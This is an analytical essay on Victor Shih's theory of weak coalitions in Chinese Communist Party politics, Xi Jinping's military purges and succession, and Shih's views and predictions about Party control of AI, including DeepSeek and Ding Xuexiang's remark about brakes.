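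The coalition did not last long after Mao died on September 9, 1976. Within a month his successor Hua Guofeng, working with the army veteran Ye Jianying and the head of the leaders' bodyguard, had arrested Mao's widow Jiang Qing and three other leading radicals. Deng Xiaoping returned to office in 1977 and soon became more powerful than Hua, who was also weak in Shih's sense. Xu, whose past had made him vulnerable only while Mao was alive to use it against him, became defence minister in 1978.

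### From Deng's successors to Xi

In the 1980s the returning veterans shared power, each in charge of a different area. Shih argues that each used a smaller version of Mao's strategy. They were old and wanted influence after retirement, so they promoted people who could not defy them. Deng and his fellow veteran Chen Yun favoured inexperienced technocrats such as Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, and were wary of promoting the well-connected princelings too fast. By the 2000s few princelings were left in top politics. But those few faced leaders with thin networks, and once Xi had come out ahead of rivals such as Bo Xilai, nobody was strong enough to stop him.

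Shih's theory explains both the collapse after Mao's death and Xi's quick consolidation of power after 2012. In both cases, an old leader protected himself by choosing weak people, who couldn't defend the arrangement once he was gone. The strategy also does harm while the leader is alive, because weak officials carry out bad policies they dare not object to and have neither the power nor the incentive to strengthen the Party's institutions.

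David M. Lampton called *Coalitions of the Weak* "a monumental book for specialists" in the *China Quarterly*, according to the book's publicity. The part on the Fourth Front Army is probably its most original. Shih told GPS News that no one in the West had researched that history. For the same reason, few other scholars can check his reading of it.

Some well-known events fit the theory badly. Mao brought Deng back in 1973 and by early 1975 had made him a Party vice chairman and chief of the army's general staff, though Deng was about as well connected as anyone. Mao purged him again in 1976, so perhaps Mao never felt threatened, but it seems weak officials alone couldn't run the country. Deng's first choices as Party leader, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, were seasoned politicians, and he turned to Jiang only after removing both. Jiang in turn built a large faction and kept much of his influence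 after he retired. An official who is weak when appointed may not stay weak, especially if the job lets him promote people.

Circular reasoning is also a risk if a historian judges officials weak because they never resisted. Shih's definition avoids this when he applies it strictly, because his database shows how large an official's network was, and whether the official had been disgraced, before the promotion.

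### Xi's colleagues and the succession

According to the publisher's description of the book, Xi may well copy Mao's strategy. But Shih told China Leadership Monitor in December 2022, two months after Xi began a third term, that it was unclear whether Xi was using this strategy and that the answer might take five or ten years to emerge. Of the other six members of the new Standing Committee, he thought only Wang Huning clearly fitted it, because Wang had spent most of his career as a kind of in-house think tank and had very few followers. Shih described three others as former secretaries of Xi's and the remaining two as men with deep family ties to him, one of whom, Li Xi, has a large faction of his own. He saw this as ordinary factional politics, in which Xi promoted people he trusted and could balance against each other.

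Shih still did not expect any of them to stand up to Xi, whatever the results of his policies. By moving decisions into leading small groups, where he outranks nearly everyone, Xi can get much of what Mao wanted from a weak coalition, even if some colleagues have large followings. In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed new rules requiring such bodies to coordinate major work without taking over other agencies' jobs. The rules did not make any other member Xi's equal, though some observers took them as a sign that he was delegating more.

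Shih's example of the problem was the zero-Covid policy of lockdowns and mass testing, which he thought would be incredibly hard to change because everyone around Xi had risen by supporting him. The interview appeared on December 1, 2022. On December 7, after street protests, the government abandoned most of the policy. Shih was wrong about how hard it would be to reverse, but the episode doesn't show that Xi's colleagues had begun to argue with him, since a leader who decides everything himself can keep a policy too long and still end it suddenly.

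Another prediction Shih made in the same interview has proved more accurate. He said that if Xi's followers began to fight among themselves, Xi might purge them as Mao had purged the surviving veterans after 1967, and promote more junior and weaker people. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers. They included He Weidong, a Politburo member and vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Miao Hua, who had run the military's political work. Both had served for years in Fujian, where Xi first made friends in the army. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice chairman, whose father had fought alongside Xi's. Xi had kept Zhang on in 2022, when Zhang was 72 and well past the usual retirement age. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin were left of the seven members the commission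 had in 2022.

These were largely Xi's own people, as Shih's scenario requires. It is unknown whether infighting caused their fall, since the official charges were corruption and disloyalty and could be true. There is also little evidence about replacements. Zhang Shengmin, who took over He's post as vice chairman, had been the military's chief discipline inspector, not a field commander, so he probably has fewer troops loyal to him than the men he outlasted, but he is neither junior nor disgraced. The Party congress due in 2027 will be a better test, because Xi will have to fill many posts at once.

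The purges also affect the succession to Xi, who turned 73 in June 2026. Mao's weak coalition collapsed quickly after his death, but veterans who had commanded armies and known each other for decades were still alive, and they settled who was in charge without a civil war. Xi has removed many of the people who might do the same now. If he died without an agreed successor, his followers would have to fight each other for power, and on Shih's reasoning that struggle could be harsher than the one in 1976. Shih and Lee's results give another reason to expect this. Officials lose promotions, and sometimes their jobs, when their patron goes, so thousands of people below the top would have a stake in who won.

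## Reading speeches and appointments: his views on AI in China

Shih first wrote about AI as a question of industrial policy. His chapter *Constructing a Chinese AI Global Supply Chain* (2021) dates the Party's close attention to the AI industry to 2017 and suggests rising tension with the United States was the likely motive. China had already included AI in its 2016 five-year plan, according to the timeline in CCTV's *从这场大会，读懂人工智能“时代之问”的中国答案* (2026).

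The chapter covers the policies that followed and how they changed the industry. Shih found that AI had become another policy tool for the Party, especially in national emergencies. He also expected subsidies and official favour for national champions to push many Chinese AI firms into closer relationships than in an open market, where a firm can easily switch suppliers. He thought some would become captive to one big customer, while the leading firms would do more of the work themselves. He found it ironic that the policies might leave China's data more fragmented.

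Some of that has happened. Alibaba, for instance, designs chips, runs data centres and trains its own models. But DeepSeek, which made Chinese AI famous in January 2025, was not one of the champions. It grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Shih told Patel he thought its money had come mainly from private investors.

### Party power before technical advice

Most of what Shih has said about AI comes from that interview, in May 2025. He applied to AI his view that the Party's leaders put their own power before expert advice. He expected the government to spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek get chips, because Xi wants to win the competition with the United States. But he thought the leaders were afraid that somebody, abroad or even inside the Party, would use AI to take power from them, so they would want a way to stop everything if they had to.

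Shih was talking about who controls AI and did not discuss the technical problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. When Patel asked what would make someone shut an AI system down, Shih gave the example of AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, spreading faster than the censors could handle.

Shih's 2023 vaccine study with Patrick Chester is the published evidence closest to his view that power comes first. Shih told Patel that state media disparaged Western vaccines and promoted Chinese ones because domestic drug companies needed the sales, partly to pay for later research in advanced biology, which Beijing treats as a strategic industry. Regulators' decisions fit this account. Gordon (2023), in *China still hasn’t approved any mRNA vaccines*, reported that China had approved none more than two years after the United States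 approved its first. China approved its first in March 2023, from a Chinese company.

The slant of the coverage is weaker evidence of an industrial motive. *Vaccines, media and politics*, a separate study of two newspapers, found that the state-run *China Daily* favoured Chinese vaccines over Western ones and that the *New York Times* did the reverse. The government does not control what the *New York Times* prints, so a newspaper can favour its own country's products without any industrial policy behind it. Shih also said that Beijing protected the drug companies because they were state-owned. Sinopharm is state-owned, but Sinovac and CanSino are not.

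### Ding Xuexiang's remark about brakes

On AI itself, Shih relied mostly on a remark that Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Standing Committee member, made at Davos in January 2025. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out until it knows what the brakes are. Shih called this extremely revealing and very different from the American approach, in which nearly every company tries to reach AGI as soon as possible.

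Ding made the remark after his speech there, in answer to a question. According to the official English summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he compared AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without a working brake. A second translation, in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, differs only in wording. In the speech itself, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), he mentions AI only briefly, as one of several promising technologies and as a field where poor countries are falling behind.

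Shih's paraphrase is fair, but he leaves out that the comparison is also an argument for speed, since a driver who trusts the brakes can go faster. Ding said that China already had robust regulation, warned against a disorderly race between countries, and wanted the United Nations to take the lead on rules, as it had on nuclear safety. He did not mention the Party's hold on power, or enemies who might use AI against it, in either version. Shih inferred those concerns from how the Party has behaved in other areas. He could well be right, but someone who had only Ding's words might just as easily conclude that Beijing was worried about accidents or wanted to slow down the Americans.

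The remark also probably revealed nothing new. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China’s AI positions at Davos* (2025) treated it as a restatement of existing policy, and Chinese leaders have kept saying similar things. In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi called for AI to be safe and controllable, and CCTV then compared AI to a fine horse that must run fast and steadily. That October, Ding told advisers to Tsinghua University's business school that China must develop AI well, use it well and govern it well, according to Xinhua's *丁薛祥会见清华大学经济管理学院顾问委员会委员代表* (2026).

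Some of the dangers that worry Chinese officials have little to do with the Party's survival. Geopolitical Monitor quotes a September 2025 government framework on AI safety that warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and of terrorists acquiring it. Any government would want safeguards against that, so Shih's explanation fits censorship better than it fits this part of Chinese policy.

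### Ding's career and posts

Shih also drew on Ding's career. Ding trained in metallurgical forging at what Shih considers a second-tier institute, then worked for decades in Shanghai, where he served three Party secretaries in turn, including Xi for one year. In 2013 he moved to Beijing as second-in-command of Xi's personal office, which he later headed. The office handles everything that reaches Xi's desk.

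Nobody seems to know why Xi trusts Ding so much. Shih searched the open literature and asked people in Shanghai but found no answer. He thought it almost certain that Ding had passed Xi information about other leaders in Shanghai, where the former leader Jiang Zemin had a stronghold, but he named no source and added that lots of people do this for Xi. His explanation for Ding's promotions, which are on the public record, is a guess.

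Shih thinks Ding is a fairly good choice to oversee AI because Ding learned in Shanghai how private companies and foreign trade work. He places Ding in the top quarter of the Politburo for the job, and perhaps in its top two or three. His example of a bad choice was He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of finance, whom he blames for a huge property bubble in Tianjin.

However, Shih was wrong about one of Ding's posts. Ding does direct the Central Science and Technology Commission, as The Wire China confirms, but Shih told Patel that since 2022 Ding had also headed the office that runs the daily work of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi chairs. That office is another name for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to a note on the agencies that issued the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI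 + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. Zhuang Rongwen became head of the CAC in July 2018, according to USITO's *CAC Leadership Changes*, and still held the post in June 2026, according to Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026).

The mistake matters because Shih reasoned that AI fell under cybersecurity and that Ding would therefore be in charge of it. If Ding ran the CAC, one trusted man would be responsible for both promoting AI and restraining it. In fact, Ding oversees science and technology, while Zhuang runs the CAC, which censors what AI produces. Premier Li Qiang is also involved. Xinhua (2026) reported that he led a State Council study session on AI in February 2026 and called for a comprehensive push in research, industry and applications. Authority over AI looks more divided than Shih suggested, at least below Xi.

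### Two claims about DeepSeek

Shih said he was "all but certain" that DeepSeek has a person or team at its headquarters who can shut it down, because every major Chinese internet company has one. He offered no direct evidence about DeepSeek, and the company's technical papers describe how it builds models, so they neither support nor contradict his claim.

Chinese law makes the claim plausible. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public and finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to fix the problem and report it to the authorities, so somebody at DeepSeek must be able to do this. The Party also works inside such companies. The Beijing Cyberspace Affairs Commission's *2026年度部门预算信息公开* lists guiding Party building at the city's internet firms among the commission's duties.

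But a switch at headquarters would only stop the service that DeepSeek runs itself. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and it can't turn off downloaded copies, such as the one Shih said some of his collaborators had on a hard drive. If the Party is as afraid of losing control as Shih believes, these releases should make it uneasy. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If Beijing did stop the releases, that would be better evidence for Shih's view than Ding's remarks at Davos.

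Shih also claimed that High-Flyer had trained DeepSeek's model partly to detect important policy documents and meetings, because government policy moves Chinese share prices. He based this on his own use of the model. When he asked what the government was doing about AI, DeepSeek gave him high-quality links to policies and officials' statements, while Baidu's model returned results that read more like social media.

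The links may show only that DeepSeek's search tool ranks official sites highly, since Shih was using the company's website, which can search the internet and pass the results to the model. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek described adding more mathematics, programming and languages to the training data, and mentioned no special effort with policy documents. High-Flyer had also said in 2023 that its AGI research would be separate from its trading. However, a company might leave a profitable technique out of its papers. Shih's collaborators could test the search explanation by asking their downloaded copy about Chinese policy with no internet connection.

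In a later post, from about autumn 2025, Shih wrote that language models were mediocre to poor at close reading of government regulations. He thought Google's Gemini was pretty good with Chinese material, but said even it missed many things that a trained analyst would find obvious. This is consistent with his praise of DeepSeek, which was for finding documents, not interpreting them. Around the same time, his colleagues launched a searchable database of thousands of hard-to-find Chinese policy documents.

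### His predictions since May 2025

Patel asked whether the Party would set up a leading small group for AGI. Shih didn't think so, because the Party cared most about security and already had a cybersecurity group. But he said a new group might be justified if DeepSeek needed every chip Huawei could make, along with land and power stations, because several parts of the government would then have to work together.

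No such group has appeared in public, though the Party does not always announce them. Shih's reason for his prediction has held up less well than the prediction itself. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions, a plan to spread AI through the whole economy. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan calls for "security and controllability" but assigns coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, rather than the cyberspace regulator.

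Shih also predicted that content would be a big roadblock for Chinese AI, because the Party would want a human checking everything. Patel objected that TikTok and other Chinese content companies had done well under censorship, and that a developer can teach a model what not to say. Shih replied that the Party would still want people to check.

The rules partly support his view. A 2024 technical standard requires companies to employ enough monitors for the size of the service. But people check only samples. Before launch, staff must review at least 4,000 items of training data and the answers to at least 1,000 test questions. A chatbot replies within seconds, so nobody can read each answer before the user does. Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that much of the control is in the models themselves. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China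 AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute describes a system of registration, censorship and quiet supervision of the labs. None of this has held companies back much so far. ByteDance and Kuaishou, two of China's biggest video companies, sell AI video generators that compete with American ones.

Shih predicted that AI would get a fair amount of money however bad local debt became, because Xi wants it. He said that some teachers and civil servants were going unpaid for four or five months of the year while money still went into defence and technology. In March 2025, two months before the interview, China's planning agency announced a fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) to guide investment in technology, The Wire China reported. The five-year plan of March 2026 continued the push and was the first since the United States imposed export controls on advanced chips,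 according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

Debt may affect the use of AI more than its development. Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* cites experts who warn that local governments short of money could slow AI's spread. A county that can't pay its teachers, for example, is unlikely to buy them AI tools. Shih's prediction is most likely to hold for the projects Xi follows personally.

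### Useful applications or AGI

Kyle Chan compares the American and Chinese strategies in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* and thinks Beijing wants useful applications more than AGI. The AI+ plan supports this, as it aims for over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 but sets no date for AGI. In posts from about December 2025, Shih summarised the industry ministry's priorities for that year without comment. They include AI phones and glasses, robots, and ways to manage the energy that computing centres use. They also include models for complex reasoning, so Beijing isn't ignoring more general abilities.

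If Chan is right, ordinary practical needs could explain the brakes, because a factory manager also wants AI that stops when told to. This is compatible with Shih's view. He told Patel that automating industry was going well and needed no new governing bodies, and that the Party's fears were about AI in government and in services such as video. The two views would differ more if a Chinese lab came close to AGI. Shih expects the Party to both want and fear AGI, while on Chan's reading Beijing is in less of a hurry to reach it.

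UC San Diego Today reported that the takeaways from the 21st Century China Center's August 2026 forum also emphasised adoption, along with global distribution, but they summarise a debate and are not evidence of what Shih thinks. His latest known comments on the subject are from a discussion of Xi's policies, including AI, that the China Speakers Bureau (2025) publicised on December 15, 2025.

Shih would cut China's subsidies for batteries and solar power, but he understands why China wants to make its own AI chips, because the United States stops Chinese companies from buying all the chips they want. He doesn't think either country needs to dominate every supply chain. He also criticised the $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas that the Trump administration announced in September 2025, writing that it would benefit all of America's technological competitors.

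China still has fewer good chips than it wants, and its companies have learned to work around the shortage. Huawei's Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 of its own processors into one computer, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.
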